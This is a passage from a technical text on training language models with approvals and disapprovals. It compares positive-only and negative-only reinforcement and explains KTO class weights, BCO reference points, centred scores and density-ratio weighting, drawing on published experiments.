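The direct way to compare rewards and penalties is to train with each alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) did this on-policy with two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The models generated eight solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and a program checked the answers. One version of each model learned only from its correct solutions, and another only from its incorrect ones.

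The researchers measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at all. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME Pass@1 | AIME Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
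| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

A model that was only penalised for wrong solutions became about as accurate as one that was also rewarded for correct ones. Rewarding correct solutions alone also raised accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved at least once in 256 attempts. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less informative because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

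Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, followed the same pattern. It stayed close to its starting level when the model trained only on incorrect solutions, fell quickly when it trained only on correct ones, and fell more gradually when it trained on both. The contrast was starker for Qwen3-4B, where training on incorrect solutions raised Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it reached in its separate "thinking" mode, while training on correct solutions made the model worse.

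These differences are odd because the two objectives are mathematically equivalent. One raises the probability of a correct solution and the other lowers the probability of an incorrect one, and the two probabilities sum to one. With unlimited fresh samples, both would give the same update, for the same reason that the baseline doesn't change the expected update in on-policy training. The differences must therefore come from practical limits, such as sampling only eight solutions per problem and making several updates on each batch.

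Small samples probably cause much of the loss of variety. If the model already solves a problem every time, training on correct solutions still reinforces whichever ones it sampled. Over many rounds, this favours a few solutions over others that are just as good. Training only on incorrect solutions produces no update from such a problem, because there are none to penalise. Adam's effect on unsampled tokens may add to the difference.

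### Tests on other models and tasks

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison on three models and found the result less general than it first appeared. On a Qwen maths model similar to the one Zhu and colleagues used, training on only correct or only incorrect solutions helped, but less than training on both. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to reason, training on either kind alone made performance worse.

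The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed under both kinds of training. When trained only on correct solutions, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. When trained only on incorrect solutions, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. The researchers attribute this to the penalties, which kept moving probability from likely tokens to all the others, including irrelevant ones. On-policy sampling limits the penalty on any one answer but evidently does not prevent this slower breakdown.

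Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, got a better result from the same DeepSeek model. Training on only incorrect solutions raised its average score on four tests unlike its training data from 59.8% to 64.7%, the same average as training on both correct and incorrect solutions. Training on only correct solutions raised the average to 61.3%, but lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 55.3% to 49.2%. Mu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, while Tang and colleagues saw damage that grew as training continued, so stopping time may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also used different training algorithms.

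The clearest failures come from tasks the model can hardly do. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on maths problems and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (MATH500) | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH500) | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
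| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

The three-token example suggests why. Penalising an answer shifts probability to the other answers the model favours, and if the model solves only 1.5% of puzzles, almost all of those are wrong too. Rewarding a rare correct solution directly makes that solution more likely. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model is already good at the task, but their results fit this only loosely. They class Llama as weak at maths, yet it gained slightly more on MATH500 from training on incorrect solutions than on correct ones. Llama could already solve a third of the problems, which may be enough for penalties to work.

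### How much weight to give each side

Given these results, the safest choice is to train on both good and bad answers, but the two still have to be weighted. Zhu and colleagues gave correct solutions a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones. If their model solved 63% of its training problems, as it did on the test set, correct solutions effectively made up about 15% of the training examples, within the 10–20% range that worked best for Le Roux and colleagues. Tang and colleagues tried several weightings and got the best results when correct solutions had half the weight of incorrect ones. They also found that the ratio of the two weights mattered more than their absolute size.

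In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested weights on open-ended medical questions, which have no single correct answer for a program to check. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets, RJUA for urology and CMD for medicine more broadly. The reward combined scores for format, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and reasoning as judged by a language model. The model wrote four answers to each question. Those that scored at or above the group's average counted as positive, and the rest as negative.

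| Weight on positive, negative | RJUA overlap | RJUA similarity | CMD overlap | CMD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.147 | 0.688 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 | 0.170 | 0.763 |
| 5, 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 | 0.173 | 0.752 |
| 1, 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 | 0.184 | 0.787 |
| 1, 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 0.187 | 0.793 |
| 0.2, 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 | 0.186 | 0.754 |
| 0.1, 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 | 0.185 | 0.808 |
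| 0.05, 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 | 0.194 | 0.778 |
| 0, 1 | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.194 | 0.792 |

On RJUA, both settings with a one-to-five ratio in favour of negatives beat all the others, and Zeng and colleagues call this ratio optimal. The results on CMD don't support so precise a figure. The best overlap there came from giving positives a twentieth of the weight or none, and the best similarity came from giving them a tenth. The two one-to-five runs differed in similarity by 0.039, more than most neighbouring ratios did. Heavily favouring positives gave poor results on both datasets.

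Even that result depends on the measure. The weight comparison used only overlap with and similarity to reference answers. In a separate comparison on CMD, a language model scored response quality at 0.783 for the positive-only model, 0.649 for the equally weighted model and 0.544 for the negative-only model, although the positive-only model was the worst of the three on overlap and similarity. On RJUA, the judge scored the positive-only and equally weighted models about the same, and the negative-only model lowest.

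Because entropy fell when positives dominated and rose when negatives did, Zeng and colleagues also proposed adjusting the weights during training. Their method, EAPO, starts the weight on positives at 0.2 and changes it in proportion to the model's entropy, so if entropy halves, the weight does too. This kept entropy steadier than fixed weights did, but the average score on RJUA was 0.664, barely above the 0.662 for negatives alone.

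### Fixed datasets and human approval

Approvals appear to matter more than disapprovals when a model trains on a fixed feedback dataset. In tests of ELBO-KTO, a variant of KTO, discarding approved examples did more damage than discarding disapproved ones. On-policy sampling, in which a model trains on its own current answers, could explain the contrast because it penalises only mistakes the model still makes. A fixed dataset may penalise responses the model would never have given, which teaches it little and can lower the probability of good answers. The approved responses in such a dataset may also be better than anything the model would write, and so more useful for training than its own successes.

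Wang and colleagues found some support for this in their study of negative learning. They took a model's responses from the end of training and measured whether the rewards and the penalties each pushed earlier saved versions of the model towards those responses. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the chosen responses contributed most of this push on prompts like those in training. On somewhat different prompts, the chosen responses contributed more at first and the rejected ones more later. In on-policy training, the penalties consistently pushed the model away from the final responses, which may have helped it keep exploring alternatives.

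However, pushing a model away from the final responses isn't necessarily harmful. The rejected responses did this early in DPO, and the chosen ones did it late. When the researchers removed either set at the stage when it was pushing away, the resulting models won fewer comparisons.

On-policy sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Le Roux and colleagues' best results also came from a fixed dataset, with most of the weight on incorrect solutions. However, the model's starting version had written those solutions, and TOPR's penalties fade, so the setting shared two advantages of on-policy training.

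Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used a fixed set of wrong answers for training without penalising the model. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. For each multiple-choice question, they picked the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. The first copy alone scored 66%, up from 60% before training, and the two together scored 81%. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added almost 15 points, while doubling the correct ones added less than one point on average. Plausible wrong answers helped most. The method suits multiple-choice questions but can't easily generate text.

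In both of these experiments, as in all the maths and logic results, the labels recorded whether an answer was correct. Such verifiable rewards differ from human approval. When a program rejects the answer to a sum, it is almost always right, and the model loses nothing by abandoning that answer. A person's thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, but also that it was too long, badly timed or unwelcome. On CMD, the language-model judge gave positive-only training a higher score, which is one sign that weights chosen for correctness may not suit looser judgements of quality.

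Mistaken disapprovals are particularly dangerous because a penalty shifts probability to other answers that were already likely. In the first three-token example, suppose the chatbot answers "Canberra" and the user, who mistakenly believes the capital is Sydney, clicks thumbs-down. One step of the same size lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 40% to 19% and raises that of "Sydney" from 50% to 71%.

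## Class weights in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Training on a fixed set of disapprovals can ruin a model if the penalties have no limit. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) avoids this with a loss in which every example's influence eventually shrinks. KTO also lets developers set the class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

### The loss

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, and each additional dollar matters less the farther the outcome is from that point. They also feel losses more strongly than gains, a tendency called loss aversion. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size.

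Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted this idea to language models by treating a response's implicit reward as the outcome. The reference point, $z_0$, is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The gap between the two is

$$u = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

and the loss is

$$\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) \ \text{ for an approved example,} \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(u) \ \text{ for a disapproved one}$$

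The loss falls as an approved response becomes more likely or a disapproved response becomes less likely, but it cannot go below zero. The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which made training numerically unstable.

Since the KL divergence $z_0$ is an average log ratio, an approved response counts as a gain only if its log ratio exceeds the average for the policy's own responses. If the model makes approved responses more likely through a crude change that also moves it far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

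Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many responses from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and the last prompt is paired with the first response. All examples in the batch use the same estimate, which training treats as a constant. The pairs are mismatched because labelled responses are often unusually good or bad for their own prompts, so their log ratios would be unrepresentative. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor estimate.

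The label ratio can affect the estimate $\hat z_0$, since the mismatched responses come from the labelled data. Training may make disapproved responses less likely after any prompt, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can make $\hat z_0$ too low. The error is probably larger when most of the batch is disapproved. Class weights don't appear in the formula for $\hat z_0$, so they can't correct the error directly.

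The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly the loss flattens. Suppose $z_0$ is zero and training makes each token of an approved 200-token answer about 10% more likely. The log ratio is then about 20, so $u$ is 2 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 10 if $\beta$ is 0.5. When $u$ is 10, the example has almost no further effect on training.

### Which examples stop contributing

The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. Since $z_0$ is a constant in training, $u$ changes only through $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, at a rate of $\beta$. One step of training therefore changes the model in proportion to

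$$+\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

for an approved example, and

$$-\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

for a disapproved one. The table compares the factor that depends on $u$ with its counterpart in the logarithmic loss that Jung and colleagues use.

| $u$ | KTO, either label | Logarithmic loss, approved | Logarithmic loss, disapproved |
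|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Under both losses, an example stops contributing once the model has learned it by making an approved response much more likely or a disapproved one much less likely. Under KTO, examples that the model gets badly wrong also stop contributing, such as an approved response that has become far less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a partial defence against noise, because a response that stays unlikely despite approval may be mislabelled. But it may instead be a hard example that the model needs to learn from, and for such cases they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

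The shape of the loss affected reasoning performance when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 52.6% with the standard loss and 43.2% with a logarithmic one. It scored 6.1% when they replaced the logistic function with a straight line, so that no example's influence faded.

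At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so $u$ is zero for every example, and each example's weight is $\beta/4$ times its class weight. KTO's first update is therefore a scaled-down version of the simple update in the one-trait model, with the same preference and imitation terms.

After that, the balance between the classes depends on their examples' values of $u$ as well as on the class weights. Suppose the weighted ratio is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z_0$ has risen to 10. If approved responses have log ratios of about 10 and disapproved ones about −10, then $u$ is about 0 for the approved examples and about −2 for the disapproved ones. The approved examples then have about 2.4 times as much total influence as the disapproved ones, even though the weighted ratio is still 1.

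Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) may have seen this in *Safe at the Margins*, when they used KTO to make an 8-billion-parameter model less toxic in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. During training, the model's divergence from the reference model jumped. The researchers suspect that the jump made the model learn mainly from approved examples and too little from disapproved ones. Supervised fine-tuning before KTO prevented the jump.

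### Loss aversion is not the default

Because KTO draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work, people often say it punishes bad responses more than it rewards good ones. Hugging Face says it weights the two classes asymmetrically "to reflect human loss aversion". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites the same supposed asymmetry to support its thesis that disapproval carries more information than approval.

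The weights for approved and disapproved responses, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both default to 1 in the original paper and in Hugging Face's software. The logistic function is also symmetric, so raising an approved response above the reference point reduces the loss by as much as lowering a disapproved response the same distance below it. Disapprovals have more influence at the start of training only if there are more of them or the developer gives them a higher weight.

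Even a higher $\lambda_U$ doesn't quite reproduce loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, because the class weight depends on the response's label rather than on which side of the reference point the response falls. An approved response that drops below the reference point would count as a loss in prospect theory, but in KTO it keeps the weight $\lambda_D$. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave weights that change during training to future work.

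### Choosing the weights

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that slightly favour approval, after correcting for the number of examples:

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

With one approved example for every ten disapproved ones, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. For the chatbot's 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals, $\lambda_D$ is 1 and $\lambda_U$ is between 6 and 9. Hugging Face recommends a narrower range of ratios, from 1:1 to 4:3, which would put the chatbot's $\lambda_U$ between 6.75 and 9.

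Some real feedback needs little or no correction. The paper-review tool's 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes have a ratio of 1.44, which is already within the wider range. The NHS assistant's 29 and 18 have a ratio of 1.61, so a $\lambda_U$ of 1.1 would be enough.

The recommended range is empirical. A weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three public datasets of human preferences, whichever label was scarcer, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that approvals should get slightly more weight because most benchmarks test whether a model can produce good answers more than whether it avoids bad ones. If so, the best ratio would depend on the benchmark.

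This range corresponds to an effective proportion of positive examples of 50–60%, far above the 10–20% that worked best for Le Roux and colleagues on maths problems. Unlike their method, TOPR, KTO gradually reduces the weight of approved examples that have become unlikely. The best ratio may depend on the loss and the task.

Class weights also affect what KTO learns when users disagree about the same answer. KTO raises the answer's probability only if the share of users who approve exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$, the same cutoff as in a weighted classifier. With $\lambda_U = 9$, it would lower the probability of an answer that 80% of users like.

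### Experiments with fewer approvals and different weights

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded increasing shares of the approved examples and adjusted the weights to stay within the recommended range. Even with 90% of the approved examples removed and $\lambda_D$ at 13.33, a Llama-7B model trained with KTO outperformed one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

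This shows that KTO can work with few approvals, but not how much the weights helped, because the experiment compared KTO with DPO rather than with equally weighted KTO on the same imbalanced data. KTO had also beaten DPO on the full data for this model, so it could lose some quality and still beat DPO.

A second experiment varied $\lambda_D$ on the same data, with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1. The researchers split each UltraFeedback preference pair into one approved and one disapproved example, then trained Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass through the dataset. Because the two classes were the same size, the weighted ratio of approved to disapproved examples equals $\lambda_D$. HumanEval tests programming.

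| Training | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 39.0% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% | 30.1% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 0.5$ | 47.0% | 30.5% | 32.2% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 0.75$ | 52.0% | 50.6% | 30.3% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 1$ | 53.5% | 52.6% | 30.9% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 1.33$ | 52.0% | 45.4% | 32.8% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = 2$ | 43.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

Equal weights gave the best results on GSM8K and BBH. Doubling the weight on approved examples lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points, and halving it lowered the BBH score by 22.1 points, well below the model's starting score. HumanEval scores changed little, with no clear pattern. Even within the recommended range, moving from 1 to 1.33 reduced the BBH score by 7.2 points, so developers still need to test several values.

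The best weight also depends on the rest of the method. In a version of KTO that drops the reference model to save memory, a $\lambda_D$ of 1.75 worked better than 1.5 or 2, which each lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

These experiments measured ability at maths, reasoning and programming. They didn't measure whether different weights made the model flatter users or refuse more requests.

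Later papers sometimes credit KTO's weights with solving imbalance without testing whether they do. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, present asymmetric weights as an advantage of their KTO variant on imbalanced data. But they trained on 400 preference pairs from each dataset, which contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, and kept both weights at 1 for the standard KTO model in their comparison.

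### When approved examples are harder to replace

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether balanced weights make up for missing examples of either kind. They worked with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Computing the exact probability of a response is impractical for such a model, so their variant of KTO, ELBO-KTO, uses an estimate of a lower bound on the log-probability. It also replaces $z_0$ with the average reward in the batch, which avoids mismatched pairs.

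After training on all of kto-mix-14k, a public dataset of about 13,500 labelled responses, the new model had a 65.9% win rate against the original model, as scored by a language-model judge. The researchers then discarded growing shares of either the approved or the disapproved examples, and set the weights so that both kinds had equal total weight ($\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$). Discarding either kind lowered the win rate, but discarding approved examples lowered it much more.

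Jindal and colleagues compare this to Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO works best when the weights slightly favour approval, but that finding is about how much total weight approvals should have. In the ELBO-KTO test the total weights were equal, so the larger loss came from having fewer different approved responses to learn from.

The result is compatible with the Llama-7B experiment, in which KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the approvals removed. Jindal and colleagues measured how much performance fell as they removed data, and a model trained with KTO can lose a lot of quality and still beat one trained with DPO.

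### What weights cannot do

As with reward models, reweighting can't make up for a kind of example missing from the data. Lim and colleagues' Singlish experiment shows how much such a gap can matter. For each unsafe prompt, their data contained an approved refusal written by GPT-4o and a disapproved answer from the original model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrongly refused 1.2% of safe prompts. KTO on the unsafe prompts alone raised this to 30.6%. When the researchers added safe prompts with approved, ordinary answers, the rate after KTO was 1.0%, and the share of unsafe prompts that drew a toxic response was almost the same (8.7%, compared with 8.4% without the safe prompts).

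Adding the safe prompts also raised the ratio of approvals to disapprovals, but changing the class weights could not have had the same effect on the model. Every approved response to an unsafe prompt was a refusal, so a higher $\lambda_D$ would have rewarded refusing more strongly without adding the necessary examples of prompts that the model should answer.

Large weights also make training noisier. A common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains is its effective sample size,

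$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. With equal weights, the chatbot's 1,000 ratings have an effective sample size of 1,000. With a weight of 9 on each disapproval, it falls to 360, and with a weight of 6 to 500. The lower end of the permitted range for $\lambda_U$ therefore has a practical advantage when disapprovals are scarce.

The noise is worse in small batches. If the chatbot's developers trained on random batches of eight ratings, about 43% of the batches would contain no disapprovals, and the rest would contain one or more, each with nine times the usual weight. In batches of 32, only about 3% would lack a disapproval. Developers can avoid the problem by putting a fixed number of each label in every batch.

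ELBO-KTO has another source of noise, because it estimates each response's probability by random sampling. Jindal and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much this makes the loss vary. The limit grows with the square of the larger class weight, so raising that weight from 1 to 9 makes the limit 81 times as high, though the actual noise may grow less. They leave finding a principled way to choose the weights for future work.

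Giving disapprovals more weight also increases the influence of mistaken ones. If 10 of the chatbot's 100 thumbs-down are mistakes, they make up 1% of the total weight when all ratings count equally, and 5% when each disapproval has a weight of 9. KTO reduces the influence of examples that the model strongly contradicts, but not at the first step, when every example still has $u = 0$.

Class weights cannot balance the data when one class has no examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO on approved responses alone and, with $\beta$ at 0.01, got almost the same average benchmark score as supervised fine-tuning on the same data (29.6 against 29.7). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the average rose slightly to 31.1. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on only disapproved responses, and recommends a conservative learning rate in that case.

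### Favouring disapproval to reduce toxicity

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest one exception to their rule. When avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing toxicity, it may be better to give disapprovals more total weight than approvals. For the chatbot, that would mean a $\lambda_U$ above 9.

No published experiment appears to have tested this suggestion directly. Giving disapprovals twice the total weight of approvals, as in the run with $\lambda_D = 0.5$, can badly damage reasoning. But the researchers reported no toxicity scores for that run, so we don't know whether the model became safer. Lim and colleagues used KTO to reduce toxicity, but they varied the training data and the form of the loss, not the balance of the class weights.

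The closest attempt is *GuardPaint* (2026), which describes training an image model to paint over nudity and violence with harmless content. The researchers chose KTO partly for its "loss-averse utility function" and weighted safe images at 1, nudity at 5 and violence at 12. The early runs failed, with the model filling the area with uniform blue patches in some and smudging the image instead of painting clothes in others. The researchers mainly blamed their adaptation of KTO to images, in which random noise was about ten times as large as the difference between safe and unsafe examples. They also objected that class weights change the size of the loss but not its shape.

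They then switched to the loss from Jung and colleagues and got the model to paint clothing over nudity. Each batch contained eight safe images and eight unsafe ones, four with nudity and four with violence, so the unsafe images had 8.5 times the total weight of the safe ones. Training can evidently succeed with weights that strongly favour disapproval, at least for images. But the researchers had also added penalties for changing the rest of the picture, and they reported no comparison with equal weights. A proper test of the suggestion would be to train a language model on the same data with several values of $\lambda_U$ and measure both its toxic answers and its refusals of harmless requests.

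## Other corrections: reference points, centred scores and matched prompts

Class weights multiply the loss of every approved or every disapproved example by a fixed number, even if one class becomes easier to learn than the other. The weights are also the same for writing prompts, where nearly every rating is a thumbs-up, and coding prompts, where users are split. Other methods change the reference point used to score each example, or compare approved and disapproved answers on similar prompts.

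### A reference point midway between the classes

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method that Jung and colleagues built on the logarithmic loss described earlier, treats the policy as a classifier whose score is the implicit reward. It places the reference point halfway between the two classes:

$$\delta = \frac{\bar r_D + \bar r_U}{2}$$

where $\bar r_D$ and $\bar r_U$ are the average implicit rewards of the approved and disapproved examples.

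The midpoint brings BCO's loss as close as possible to DPO's. For an approved response with implicit reward $r_w$ and a disapproved one with $r_l$, the two BCO terms add up to

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-(r_w - \delta)} + e^{\,r_l - \delta}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the same expression without the last two exponentials, and the sum of those two is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. If the rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The BCO terms add up to 1.36 when $\delta$ is 0 and to 0.63 when $\delta$ is 2, the midpoint.

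The position of $\delta$ also acts as a hidden class weight. Approved examples influence the update in proportion to $\sigma(\delta - r)$, and disapproved ones in proportion to $\sigma(r - \delta)$. The table continues the example, with average rewards of 3 for approved examples and 1 for disapproved ones.

| Reference point | $\delta$ | Influence of an approved example | Influence of a disapproved example |
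|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Midpoint of the two class averages | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average of all examples, 90% approved | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

With $\delta$ at zero, each disapproved example counts about 15 times as much as an approved one, but with $\delta$ at the midpoint they count equally. BCO's formula also averages the loss over each class separately, so both classes have the same total weight however many examples each contains. For the chatbot's 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals, this has the same effect as setting $\lambda_U$ to 9.

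KTO's reference point cannot go below zero, and Jung and colleagues argue that this limit hinders training. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the averages for approved and disapproved examples fall to −1 and −3, BCO's reference point falls to −2, and both classes have equal influence. KTO's stays at zero, which gives an approved example more than four times the influence of a disapproved one. The argument applies most directly when the reference model, or one like it, wrote the labelled responses.

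In experiments with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the midpoint worked noticeably better than a reference point of zero. BCO roughly matched DPO on two datasets of preference pairs. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with helpfulness scores, Jung and colleagues counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO with all four models on this dataset, while KTO beat DPO only with the smaller ones. The two paired datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, so their results support the choice of reference point but don't test it on lopsided data.

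### Tracking the two classes separately

The last row of the table shows the effect of pooling all the examples into one average. The pooled average is $p\,\bar r_D + (1-p)\,\bar r_U$, where $p$ is the approval share, so it moves toward whichever class is larger. At 90% approval it is 2.8, close to the average approved reward of 3. Approved examples then seem barely better than the reference point, and training keeps pushing them up, while disapproved examples seem well below it and lose influence. Each approval counts 3.2 times as much as each disapproval, in addition to any advantage in numbers. At 10% approval, the effect is reversed.

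*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* identifies this drift as a weakness of BCO, which it says averages both classes together within each batch. But the formula from Jung and colleagues weights the two class averages equally, so the drift arises only if the software pools the examples. Pooling is tempting because a small batch often contains no disapprovals from which to calculate $\bar r_U$.

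*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* addresses this by keeping a separate moving average for each class. After each batch, the software shifts each average slightly toward the batch's value for that class, then places $\delta$ midway between the two averages. If a batch has no disapprovals, the disapproved average can stay where it was.

C-BPO adapts a model to one person's writing by treating that person's past texts as approved examples and other people's texts as disapproved ones. Other people's texts are usually far more numerous, so the researchers tested 0.5, 1 and 1.5 of them for each of the user's own, using the 40 users with the longest histories. Without the separate averages, performance fell noticeably when the ratio moved away from one to one. At 1.5 to one, with little of the user's history, the model did worse than one that had simply imitated the user's texts. Separate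 averages largely prevented these losses. With plenty of history, the choice of reference point mattered less.

These ratios are mild. At 1.5 to 1, pooling moves $\delta$ by only a tenth of the distance between the class averages, compared with four tenths at nine to one. The new method also smooths its estimates over many batches, which may account for some of the benefit. A test at nine to one that smoothed both versions equally would separate the two explanations.

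Even equal numbers and a well-placed reference point don't help if the disapproved examples aren't bad. The main experiments used one text by other people for each of the user's own, and scored each method by its output's word overlap with what the user wrote. Ordinary BCO scored slightly lower than imitation on all five writing tasks. Other people's texts also contain good grammar and relevant facts, and BCO penalised those along with the differences in style. C-BPO estimates how much the two sets of texts overlap and subtracts that share from the penalty. It outscored both methods on all five tasks, including product reviews, where it scored 0.353, compared with 0.315 for BCO and 0.319 for imitation.

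### Scores centred on the average label

A developer can also balance the classes by changing the numbers that stand for approval and disapproval. The starting point is a way of rewriting the DPO loss. For a preference pair with margin $m = r_w - r_l$, the loss equals

$$-\tfrac12 r_w + \tfrac12 r_l + \tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The first two terms use the preference, with a label of $+\tfrac12$ for the chosen response and $-\tfrac12$ for the rejected one. The bracket is a regulariser, a term that restrains training whichever response the rater preferred. It is smallest when the two rewards are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Once the labels are separated from the regulariser, they no longer have to come in pairs.

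Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) uses this separation to train on pairs, single judgements or numerical scores. It is a different method from the KTO variant with a similar name. For single judgements, PRO subtracts the average label from each label. In the chatbot's log, the average is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so each approval scores $+0.1$ and each disapproval $-0.9$. The 900 approvals then total $+90$ and the 100 disapprovals $-90$. A mean baseline in REINFORCE balances the classes in the same way.

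The effect of centring depends on which examples enter the average. If each prompt has only one rated answer, the prompt's average equals that answer's label, and every centred score is zero. A log of single ratings therefore needs an average over many prompts. Like a $\lambda_U$ of 9, an average over the whole log balances approving and disapproving feedback overall but not within each topic.

Centring also doesn't limit the penalty on disapproved responses, and DPO's regulariser restrains only the gap between the two responses in a pair. PRO approximates a more complete regulariser, which is meant to stop both responses in a pair from becoming less likely together. In its developers' experiments, PRO outperformed existing methods with pairs, single judgements and numerical scores.

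### Matching prompts with density ratios

To balance approval and disapproval within each topic, the original 2024 version of BCO adds another correction. It multiplies the loss of each disapproved example by a density ratio, which compares how common its prompt is in the two classes:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{approved})}{P(x \mid \text{disapproved})}$$

In the chatbot's log, writing accounts for 88% of approvals but 10% of disapprovals, so a disapproved writing example gets a weight of 8.8. Coding accounts for 12% of approvals and 90% of disapprovals, so a disapproved coding example gets a weight of 0.14.

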